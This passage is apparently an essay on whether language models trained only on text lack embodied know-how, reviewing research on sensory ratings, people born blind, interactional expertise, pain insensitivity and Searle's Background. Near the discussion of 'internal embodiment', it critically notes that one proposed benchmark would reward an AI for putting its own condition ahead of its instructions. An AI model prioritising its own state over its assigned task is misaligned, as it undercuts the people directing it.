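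Training on Dutch ratings of the senses improved the model's English ratings, and even its ratings of movement, which the Dutch data did not cover. But training on multiple-choice questions about the senses barely improved the ratings. Wu and colleagues conclude that improvement depends on the form of the training exercise as well as its subject. A developer therefore could not assume that training a model on sensory ratings would also make it better at planning flats.

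### Knowing something when asked and thinking of it unasked

If asked, a current assistant will very probably say that a low sofa is hard to get up from with a weak hip. But the daughter asks only for a safe flat, so the assistant has to think of the sofa unprompted. The main experiments in *The Grounding Gap* are relevant to this difference because they compare how models respond when someone names the topic with what they bring up unprompted.

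Chlapanis and colleagues started from a German study in which people listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". These illustrate the study's four categories: things people sense or do (hug), social things (friends), inner states or emotions (joy) and verbal associations (sun). The 21 models listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, and did this ten times. Another model sorted these properties into the four categories, and a manual check showed that using a model for this hardly affected the results. The researchers then tested whether, for example, the nouns for which people listed many emotions were also those for which the models did.

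The language models' answers mostly did not match people's. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, correlated with people at about 0.37, while two groups of people correlated with each other at 0.97. The leading models listed many more verbal associations and many fewer inner states than people did. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even when they were from different companies.

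| | Listing what comes to mind | Rating, all 14 dimensions | Rating, movement only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Each figure in the table is a correlation with people's answers. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 can say quite accurately how strongly a word relates to emotion or touch, but it does not mention emotion or touch for the same words that people do. Chlapanis and colleagues found more signs of unused knowledge inside two small Gemma models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into components that researchers can study one at a time. Some components followed people's ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did. When the researchers held the component for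 inner states at a high level, the share of inner states in the model's lists rose by about nine percentage points. Xu, Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that a model does not necessarily use the internal states they studied when it generates text in the ordinary way.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the people in the first study answered in German about German words, while the models read English translations. A second experiment avoided this problem by using 236 abstract English words, and found much the same gap (at best about 0.36 for models, 0.91 for people). But its instructions were to give clues that would help a partner guess the word, not to list just anything that came to mind. A model might do well at that game with clues that people would not choose.

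The human standard is also high because it comes from comparing two panels of people. In the second experiment, each panel had about 30 members, and averaging over that many people removes most of their individual quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to the number of people in it, implies that if two panels of 30 correlate at 0.91, two single people would correlate at only about 0.25, and one person would correlate with a panel at about 0.48. Running one model ten times is more like questioning one person ten times than like questioning ten people, so a fair target for a model lies between 0.48 and 0.91. Models still fall short of it, and their resemblance to one another suggests a real difference from people, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the figures alone.

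A difference from people is not always a mistake. For example, "sun" is a good word to associate with sympathy. The models also came closer to people on concrete words, where the best model reached 0.53, than on abstract ones. If lacking a body fully explained the differences, one might expect the models to do worse on concrete words, because people have physical experience of things like chairs but not of abstractions like justice.

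Even with those reservations, the contrast matters because it separates two ways text might fall short. If a model didn't know that low sofas are hard to get up from, developers would have to supply that fact, but if it knows this and doesn't think of it, a reminder may be enough. The assistant could write itself a short list of questions about how the mother will stand up, turn, reach and carry things in each room. Those questions would be an adequate substitute for the know-how, though a nurse would notice problems faster.

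A defender can reply that know-how was always supposed to be the ability to notice things, so a model that needs reminding lacks exactly what step 3 says it lacks. The reply has some force in cases where nobody knows what to remind it of. The bookcase that serves as a handhold would turn up on a list of questions about standing, but perhaps not the mother's habit of sleeping on the sofa. How often this happens in practice is a matter for tests of whole tasks, and lists of associations are a long way from those. (A similar gap, between the rules a model can state and what it does, appears in studies of models' conduct.)

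### Adding pictures

Early evidence suggested that images can teach a model things that text leaves out. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4, which had learned from images, with GPT-3.5, which had not. GPT-4's agreement with people improved most on the dimensions most closely tied to sight. How closely a dimension was tied to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with about 26% for Gemini over PaLM. Ratings of touch also improved, possibly because seeing a surface teaches something about how it feels.

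But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. Xu, Peng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, and found it comparable to GPT-4. The ratings in *The Grounding Gap* also suggest that training on images isn't necessary. Alibaba's text-only Qwen3 8B reached 0.81 on the sensory dimensions, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a model of the same size and family that was also trained on images, reached 0.30.

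A fairer comparison is between a text model and a model built from it by adding images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, which tested 30 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people should be able to answer by imagining an experience, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. In four matched pairs, the models with images scored on average only 2.32 percentage points higher than the text models they came from. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for people.

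On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and people scored 88%. The models lost their points on the visual questions, where no model scored much above 61% and people scored 85%. They did worst on questions about turning and folding shapes, rotating written symbols, and the positions of body parts. One question asked how the distance between the knee and the hip changes during a whipping kick. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it shrinks as the leg bends, but the thigh bone keeps the distance fixed.

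Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to weak spatial reasoning, since the mistakes did not cluster around any particular shape, symbol or body part. That is a different problem from never having felt anything. Models that have never tasted lemon do well on sourness, presumably because people often write about it, but people seldom describe the position of their limbs. Extra training on some of the questions raised GPT-4o mini's score on those about the body from 48% to 65%, while people scored 90%. For the mother, this weakness is more worrying than any ignorance of smells, because standing up from a low seat depends on where the feet, hips and hands are. However, the result describes models from 2024, and developers have since had reason to train spatial reasoning.

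Images may also help only if a model combines them with words in the right way. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted experiments that psychologists use to test whether readers picture what a sentence implies. A sentence about an egg in a frying pan, for instance, implies that the egg is out of its shell without saying so. Across four studies, the models were sensitive to implied colour and shape but not to implied size, orientation or loudness, and they did not fully account for people's responses. ViLT, which processes words and images together, predicted people's responses to shape better than CLIP, which processes them separately, even though CLIP was trained on far more data.

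### Adding action

Pictures show what bodies do from the outside, so a stricter test of step 3 would compare a system that learned words by acting with one that learned them by reading. Milano and Nolfi (2026) attempted this on a very small scale in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*. Their agent operates in a simulated room of six by six squares with a few balls, boxes and keys. It can turn, move forward, pick things up, put them down and open doors. Starting with no knowledge of words, it learned from 10,000 demonstrations to follow 108 commands, such as "go to the red ball" and "escape from the blue box".

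Milano and Nolfi studied an agent that learned what commands mean by carrying them out. For each command, they found the 15 others that the agent's network represented most similarly, and did the same for several language models. The agent's lists overlapped with those of the text-trained Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models by about 70%, compared with about 13% expected by chance. The overlap with CLIP, which had learned from images, was only 31%. This suggests that the agent groups commands in much the same way as a system trained only on text.

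The comparison is easier to pass than it sounds, because the 108 commands combine six phrases with three objects and six colours, and any network that sorts them by these parts will produce similar groups. When the researchers looked only at the single most similar command, the agent and the text-trained models agreed about 5% of the time, only a few percentage points above chance. The agent also has no weight, no joints and nothing to lose by choosing badly. Milano and Nolfi take the result as evidence that the agent and the models organise meaning in similar ways, not that they have the same understanding. The result still counts against the idea that words learned through action must be organised quite differently from words learned through text.

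### Testing for what words leave out

Almost every test described so far consists of words. The researcher types a question, the model produces a number, a list or a letter, and the researcher compares it with what people wrote. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, who worked on the affordance study, sees a difficulty in this that better questions cannot remove. To test whether a text-only model can do something, argues Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, a researcher must first express the task in language:

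1. A test for such a model needs a question in words and an answer in words.
2. A researcher can therefore test only those abilities that words can express.
3. If words can express the question and its right answer, a system could in principle learn from words to give that answer, if only by memorising it.
4. So a test of this kind cannot show that anything lies beyond the reach of text.

When a model fails a question, as GPT-3 did when it chose the stone, this shows only that the particular model has not learned the answer. A success is also hard to interpret, because the model may have reached the right answer in a different way from people. Trott thinks researchers should keep changing the questions to catch such shortcuts, as Glenberg and Jones did with the light bulb, but that some uncertainty will always remain.

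The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that severe pain destroys language, and that other people can easily doubt or overlook it. Doctors have still found ways to put part of it into words. The psychologist Ronald Melzack helped develop a questionnaire on which patients choose among groups of adjectives. Words such as "flickering", "pulsing" and "throbbing" together indicate a pain that comes and goes in a rhythm. A model can learn from thousands of such answers which words go with which injuries, but more questionnaires could not settle whether it has learned anything about pain itself.

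Trott's point helps the critic more than the defender. Most of what the assistant does for the mother ends in a message to a handyman or an order to a shop, and a model could in principle learn from text anything that can go into a message. The defender would have to show that models do not in fact learn it, or that they fail to use it at the right moment. A trial could count falls and failed attempts to stand in homes arranged by a model and in homes arranged by a nurse. This would come closer to showing it than another set of ratings, because the results would not depend on how well anybody had put the experience into words.

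## What people without a sense, a skill or a feeling show

Some people lack one kind of experience that most of those around them have had. A person born blind has never seen red, a sociologist may spend years among physicists without doing any physics, and a few people are born unable to feel pain. All of them have heard other people talk about what they lack. If they understand it well, the experience is not necessary for understanding it, but any characteristic mistakes they make suggest what talk leaves out. They still have bodies, other senses, and families or colleagues who answer their questions, so their success cannot show that a system with none of these would succeed too.

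### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a blind person understand light and colour. A blind person told that marigolds are yellow might repeat the word but think it described how marigolds feel. Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, has tested such ideas with people born blind.

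Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Each person sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They then correlated the two groups' piles. They also scored how easy each property is to put into words, using the labels that sighted people gave their piles. The score is roughly the chance that two words picked at random from the labels are the same.

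| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted people's piles | Consistency of sighted people's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not what colour it is. This fits the finding that blind and sighted people agreed least about colour. If blind people were remembering what sighted people had told them, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, because "white" and "grey" are so easy to pass on.

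The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe. Inference was occasionally more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

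Blind participants also knew more about differences between groups of animals than about differences within a group. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

Locke's followers have another explanation for the results. Blind people have felt round and rough things, so a description of shape or texture connects with something they know, whereas "white" does not. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out, and *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* gives it some support. Blind people in that study used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects that nobody can handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle. If touch explains why blind people do well on shape, their success is weaker evidence about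 a model trained only on text.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared what 20 blind and 19 sighted people understood about colour. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But the groups agreed about which kinds of things have a consistent colour. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match and that two books might well not. The researchers also described an imaginary island with unfamiliar objects, such as green "Enly" gems that the islanders used for power, and asked how likely another object of the same kind was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, as Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*.

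Nobody could have remembered a fact about Enly gems, so the blind participants must have applied a general understanding of why things have the colours they do, which they had acquired without seeing any colours. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a revealing error from the same research, in which some blind participants thought that polar bears were black and explained that this helped the bears absorb heat. They were wrong about the fur, but polar bears do have black skin underneath, and biologists think it helps them absorb heat.

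Bedny's group later put similar questions to a language model. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours 60 objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups and GPT-4 gave higher numbers when having many colours would help the object do its job. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's estimates correlated with that group's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individual participants, whether blind or sighted.

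A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but when explaining its answer about a manual, it referred to manuals it had "seen". Hauptman and colleagues suspect that people reason from the maker's purpose, while a model may rely more on the large amount of text it has stored. Their results don't settle this, because they cover only 30 pairs of objects and one model from 2023.

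Models now do better than many people born blind on simple facts about colour. GPT-4, trained on text, answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. Language must therefore contain facts about colour that many blind people never learn. Models probably pick them up because they are trained on far more language than anyone hears in a lifetime. The gaps in blind people's knowledge are thus a poor guide to the limits of what a model can learn.

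The success of people who lack a sense does not guarantee that a model will succeed. *Making sense of sensory language*, a review of research on people born deaf or blind, attributes their knowledge to language combined with their other senses and their mental and social abilities. Trott also warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable.

One finding does resemble the results for models, which could rate words much as people do but mentioned different things when unprompted. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. Similarly, a blind helper in the mother's flat might know that a dark rug on a dark floor is hard to see, but not think of it until somebody asked about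 contrast.

### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) used brain imaging to compare where sighted people and people blind from birth or early life store knowledge of the colours of objects. An area towards the front of the left temporal lobe, which lies behind the temple, held this information in both groups, but the visual cortex held it only in the sighted. They concluded that the brain has one form of knowledge that comes from the senses and another that comes from language and reasoning.

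In the Harvard Gazette's *Making sense of how the blind ‘see’ color* (2019), Alfonso Caramazza, a Harvard psychologist who took part in this research, compares how blind people learn about red to how everyone learns about quarks. No one has seen a quark, but physicists understand them well.

This gives step 2 of the argument some support. If sighted people have a form of knowledge that blind people cannot get from language, sensory experience adds something different in kind. But a difference in where or how the brain stores knowledge need not lead to a difference in judgement. Wang and colleagues found that blind and sighted people behaved in partly similar ways when they used their knowledge of objects' colours.

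The sensory form may also depend on language. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 stroke patients, whose damage was mostly outside the visual areas that respond to colour. The patients looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red. In patients with more damage to the fibres linking those visual areas to a language area, the visual areas held less information about the objects' colours. These patients also did worse on tests of what colour things are, including tests that did not use words. This held after the researchers allowed for the total amount of brain damage. The results are correlations in a small group, but they suggest that people rely partly on language to know the colours even of things they have seen many times.

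Bedny's group doubts that the difference between blind and sighted brains extends far. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people judged how similar words were in meaning. The two groups differed most about birds and mammals and least about verbs for actions of the mouth. But their brains responded similarly to the names of animals and even to verbs such as "sparkle", which describe things that can only be seen. Colour may therefore be an unusually favourable case for the theory of two forms.

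### Fluency without practice

Harry Collins, the sociologist who sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by events such as the collision of black holes. He did not build detectors or analyse their data. But according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he came to realise that he had absorbed enough of the physicists' language and culture to more or less pass as one of them. He calls this *interactional expertise*, fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out.

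In 2006, Collins tested his own fluency in gravitational-wave physics. A physicist in the field set seven questions, and a second physicist and Collins each answered them in writing. Nine physicists in the field then compared the two sets of answers without knowing who wrote which. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The test covered only written answers, so it did not show whether he could have found a fault in a detector.

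Collins and his colleagues used the same method, which they call the imitation game, with people who are colour-blind. A judge who sees colours normally sends questions to two hidden people. One also sees colours normally and answers honestly, while the other is colour-blind and pretends not to be. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that the judges could not tell them apart. People who see colours normally were easier to catch when they pretended to be colour-blind, which shows that the game can expose a pretender. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, whereas most people who see colour have rarely heard much about being colour-blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise* concludes more generally that people who have mixed enough with a group talk like its members, while people who have not give themselves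 away.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former student of Collins who later worked with Dreyfus, and Francisco Lima objected in 2016 that the result may have more to do with the judges. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly think the colour-blind read traffic lights only by the position of the lamp, so they can ask about traffic lights to catch someone who is pretending. Judges who have always seen colours take them for granted and struggle to think of an equally good question.

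Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that the judge makes a difference. But they reply that a pretender still has to give believable answers, and that the colour-blind judges could only have learned what other people believe about them by talking to those people. Both points seem fair. The experiments show that people can learn a lot through talk, but a cleverer judge might have found the limits of what they had learned. Most colour-blind people also see some colours, so they had some experience of colour to draw on.

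Interactional expertise is close to what the assistant in the mother's flat needs. An occupational therapist with healthy hips has never struggled out of a low sofa, but has listened to hundreds of people who have, and can arrange a room for them. The therapist has usually watched them too. Ribeiro distinguishes three ways of learning about a practice: from talk alone, from talk while present and watching, and by doing it. He and Lima argue that how people learn limits what they can understand, and report that trainees found it useful to visit the place where they would later work. Collins and Evans answer that being there makes learning faster, but that enough talk could in principle lead to the same understanding. They point out that the trainees' remarks do not show what the trainees would have learned from more talk.

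If Collins and Evans are right, this counts against step 3, but it does not show that reading is enough. Collins ranks what a person learns from a field's published papers below interactional expertise, because papers don't show which results insiders take seriously and which they quietly ignore. A person has to talk with insiders to learn that. A language model's training text includes many informal conversations, such as those on patients' forums, but the model has only read them, without taking part or being corrected when it misunderstood.

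### How much body Madeleine had

The dispute between Collins and Dreyfus came to centre on a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), Sacks described a sixty-year-old woman he called Madeleine, who had been blind since birth and had cerebral palsy. Her family had looked after her all her life, and she had never used her hands, even to read Braille, so other people had read to her. Sacks expected her to be mentally impaired as well but found her intelligent, eloquent and widely read.

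Collins saw Madeleine as a counterexample to Dreyfus, because she should have understood very little if understanding the human world depended on moving about in it and handling things. He explains her case with a distinction from *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004). A community's language depends on what its members' bodies are like, so there would be no talk of tennis if nobody had ever played. But an individual who joins the community can learn that language without the same kind of body, so someone who has never been able to sit can still know what a chair is.

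Collins took this further with his *minimal embodiment thesis*. If a person can understand a practice from language alone, they need only enough of a body to process speech. The thesis applies only to individuals. Collins thinks a species without bodies could not have developed anything like human culture.

Dreyfus replied that Madeleine had much more than a minimal body. It had an inside and an outside, other people could move it around, and she had physical and emotional feelings, all of which helped her empathise with others. The philosopher Evan Selinger argued that she could extrapolate from what her own body did to what other bodies do. Ribeiro and Lima added that people had fed, washed and carried her, and that she had been hungry, ill, loved and sad.

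Some of what Sacks reported supports these critics. Madeleine could feel touch, warmth and pain in her hands, but she could not use them to recognise objects. Sacks asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach now and then, and one day she reached out and took a bagel. Within a year she was modelling heads in clay.

Collins and Evans grant, for the sake of argument, that Madeleine had far more than a minimal body and that her case does not support the minimal embodiment thesis. But they think the critics have conceded something more important, because if being carried and fed was enough bodily experience for her to understand the lives of people who walk and cook, conversation must have supplied most of the rest. They ask what would have stopped her from learning to understand gravitational-wave physics in the same way.

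Dreyfus and Collins could both be right about Madeleine. A little bodily experience may have been indispensable, and conversation may then have added a great deal to what she understood. She would probably have known better than a healthy son how it feels to depend on somebody's arm to get out of a chair. A language model has read more than she ever heard, but it has no experience of its own to extrapolate from. Since Madeleine had both a body and a lifetime of conversation, her case cannot show how much she would have understood from conversation alone.

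### Judging pain without having felt it

A rare inherited condition leaves some people unable to feel pain from birth. As children they often bite their tongues, burn themselves or walk on broken bones, because nothing warns them to stop. They have to learn from other people what is dangerous. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues published a study of how 12 people with this condition judge the pain of others, entitled *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*

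The participants read or heard descriptions of painful events and rated how much each would hurt. They looked at faces and judged how much pain the person was in. They also watched video clips of accidents that would normally hurt, but could not see or hear the victims' reactions.

People who cannot feel pain gave the descriptions ratings that did not differ from those of people who can, and the two groups judged the faces very similarly. People who cannot feel pain gave significantly lower ratings to the video clips, and their ratings varied more from person to person. Among them, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher ratings of pain. Danziger and his colleagues found no such link in the comparison group.

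The study shows that people can learn which events hurt, and roughly how much, without ever having been hurt in that way. But they had no reliable sense of the pain when they saw only the event. The assistant is in a similar position, because it has photographs of a sofa and a bookcase but none of the mother's face as she tries to stand. With only the photographs, its task is something like the third one in the study, but if the daughter describes how her mother gets up, it is something like the first, in which the participants did well.

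The comparison with language models is loose, and 12 people is a very small sample, though the condition is so rare that a large study would be difficult. People who cannot feel pain have still been frightened, exhausted and ill, and they have watched relatives wince. In a later brain-imaging study, Danziger and other colleagues found that two brain areas that usually respond to the sight of someone else's pain also responded in people with the condition. They may therefore draw on other feelings to understand pain, and a language model lacks those feelings too. The results still count against the view that nobody can grasp a feeling without having had it.

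### EVR and the gambling task

Unlike the people described so far, who were missing an experience, the patient known as EVR had had the usual experiences. He was a successful accountant with a family when, at 35, an operation to remove a brain tumour destroyed much of the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985. His intelligence and memory remained well above average, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt after going into business with a man others had warned him about, and was divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving past each one to see how busy it was.

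Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested whether EVR had forgotten how to behave. They asked him to think of solutions to social problems, predict the consequences of actions and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as other people or better. *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes a patient with this history, whom Damasio calls Elliot. Elliot produces a long list of sensible options and then remarks that he still wouldn't know what to do.

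Damasio explained such cases with the *somatic marker hypothesis*, which can be set out as follows:

1. When a choice turns out well or badly, the person has a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach, and the brain links that reaction to the kind of situation.
2. When the person later considers a similar option, the brain brings back the reaction, or a simulation of it.
3. The reaction marks the option as promising or dangerous, often before the person has thought it through, and so leaves fewer options to reason about.
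4. Damage like EVR's breaks the link in the second step. The person still knows the facts, but no option feels better or worse than another.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties are so large that players lose $250 overall for every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but players gain $250 overall for every ten. Healthy players gradually move to the decks with the smaller payments, while patients with damage like EVR's tend to keep choosing the decks that lose them money.

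In 1997 the group measured how much players' skin sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more when they were about to draw from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients did not show this reaction. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

Critics have questioned almost every link between these findings and the hypothesis. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Healthy players may therefore have been acting on what they knew rather than on a bodily hunch. Ian Tomb and colleagues had earlier changed the payments so that the good decks had both the bigger wins and the bigger losses, and players then sweated more before choosing the good decks. The sweating may therefore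 reflect how much is at stake. Damasio's group replied that a bodily signal can mark a good option as well as a bad one. If so, sweating alone does not show whether the signal is steering the player away from a deck.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered another explanation of the patients' choices in 2005. The bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to change their minds once the penalties arrive. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage chose as well as healthy people. They may therefore have trouble unlearning a first impression. Other researchers found that people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nervous system from producing normal bodily reactions, could still do well on the task. This is compatible with Damasio's theory, in which the brain can simulate a reaction without the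 body producing it. But if a simulation is enough, people don't need an actual bodily reaction at the moment of choice.

EVR's difficulties in life remain striking even if the card game does not explain them. They give step 3 little support, however. He had lived in a healthy body for 35 years, and he kept what he had learned about people. What he lost was the ability to turn this knowledge into decisions, and it is not clear that bodily feeling was the missing part. (Language models also sometimes state a norm and then break it, but they may do so for quite different reasons.)

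### The proposal to give AI an inner body

Damasio and four colleagues have since applied this line of thought to AI in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in the journal *Neuron*. They argue that robotics research has concentrated on *external embodiment*, or interacting with the world, and neglected *internal embodiment*, which they define as the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. In people this includes sensing hunger, temperature and fatigue and keeping them within safe limits. They claim that AI systems need a counterpart to internal embodiment if they are to generalise as people do and behave well towards others.

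UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body.'* explains that an AI's counterpart to a body need not copy human biology. It could be a set of lasting signals that track states such as uncertainty, confidence and processing load, and that influence what the system does. Marco Iacoboni, a senior member of the team, says in the same release that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation.

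Kadambi and colleagues' main illustration is a *point-light display*, a picture of about a dozen dots placed at the joints of a human body. People immediately see a person in it. Gemini 2.0 took the dots for a constellation. Newer models recognised the figure, but when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed. These models were current in October 2025, and the researchers expect better training to overcome such failures.

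The test has little to do with internal embodiment. A system could track its own energy perfectly and still not recognise a tilted figure, or it could learn to recognise one from more pictures. UCLA Health reports the team's view that people succeed because of a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also mentions that newborn babies, who have had hardly any, can recognise the figure. Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza found in 2016 that five people born without arms, or with very short ones, recognised and predicted other people's arm and hand movements as quickly and accurately as anyone else. They must have learned this from watching, or not needed to learn it.

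Kadambi and colleagues present their paper as a research proposal and don't demonstrate any of the safety benefits. The closest evidence they cite comes from simple simulated agents, trained by reinforcement learning, that helped each other only when one agent's internal state affected the other's. Nobody has shown that the same would happen in a large language model. Some of what they want may not need anything like a body. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large language models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and developers can penalise a model for being confidently wrong.

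Kadambi and colleagues also propose tests of progress. In one, an agent's simulated energy and temperature rise and fall, and it has to keep them stable by "resting" or looking for "food", even when this conflicts with its assigned task. Another would measure whether agents share resources with an agent in distress. The first test would reward a system for putting its own condition ahead of its instructions. This is close to a tendency that Anthropic's constitution warns against, in which a model learns to protect itself before it helps anyone. Similarly, being tired may help a nurse recognise tiredness in a patient, but it can also make her hurry.

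## Working out what someone wants in an unfamiliar situation

Someone can know a lot about sore hips without knowing what a particular person with a sore hip wants. Step 1 of the argument is that working this out in an unfamiliar situation draws on know-how gained through bodily practice, and step 4 is the prediction that text-trained models will get it wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how listeners work out what someone wants, and researchers have since tested models on many of the same problems.

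### What the sentence says, what the speaker means and what the request is for

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished the literal meaning of a sentence from what a speaker means by it. In an example from 1975, a driver beside a stationary car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, she has only told him where a garage is. She also means that it is probably open and has petrol to sell, and the driver can infer this because he assumes she is trying to help. Grice thought that conversation depends on such assumptions. Listeners expect speakers to say enough but not too much, to say what they believe, to keep to the point and to be clear. A speaker can also withdraw what she has suggested without contradicting what she said, as the passer-by would if she added "but it's closed today".

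The purpose behind a request can go beyond both. The driver wants to get home, so a passer-by with a full petrol can in her car would help him more by offering it than by giving directions.

The daughter's message has the same three layers. She writes that the flat should be safe. She means safe from falls, by tomorrow, not safe from burglars. Her purpose is to help her mother recover at home. An assistant that tapes down the cables and leaves the low sofa alone has understood her sentence and most of what she meant, but has not done enough to help her mother recover.

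### Common ground

People can leave so much out because they rely on common ground, the knowledge they share and know they share. The psychologist Herbert Clark, who developed the idea in *Using Language* (1996), traced it to three main sources. Two people may belong to the same community, such as nurses or Londoners, they may be looking at the same things, or they may have talked before.

In 1986, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had one person describe 12 abstract figures to a partner behind a screen, who had to put matching cards in the same order. Each pair did this six times. At first a speaker might need a long description of somebody skating with both arms out in front, but by the end "the ice skater" was enough. Over the six rounds of talking, the average fell from about 41 words per figure to about 8.

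Michael Schober and Clark then let other people listen in. The overhearers heard every word from the beginning but matched the figures less accurately than the partners did. A confused partner could say so, and the speaker would try again until the two agreed, but an overhearer had to rely on whatever description had satisfied the partner.

During pretraining, a language model is in much the same position as the overhearers, since it takes part in none of the conversations it processes. The overhearers had human bodies, but their bodily experience did not make up for being unable to take part. Once people use the model, though, it can ask them questions as a conversation partner would.

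### Dice, and a hamburger in plastic

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone saying, "Show the children a game." The listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice, and excluded them, when he gave the order. The speaker need not have, so a person's intent can include limits they have never thought about. Guessing the speaker's thoughts won't reveal such limits, so a listener who wants to respect them has to judge the case as the speaker would.

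John Searle, the philosopher who invented the Chinese room, described a stranger failure in 1978. A customer orders a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard. The waiter brings exactly that, sealed inside a cubic yard of solid plastic that only a jackhammer could open. Searle held that the waiter has not carried out the order, even though nothing in its words mentions plastic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

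1. An order's words settle what would count as carrying it out only if the listener also makes certain assumptions, for instance that the customer wants to eat the hamburger now.
2. The speaker could state one of these assumptions, but others would remain. "Not sealed in plastic" still permits a hamburger a mile wide.
3. Each added sentence depends on assumptions of its own. A waiter could take "no plastic" to forbid a plastic tray.
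4. So no list of added sentences, however long, removes the need for assumptions that nobody has stated.
5. What listeners rely on in the end must therefore be something other than more sentences. Searle called it the Background, a set of abilities and habits for dealing with the world.

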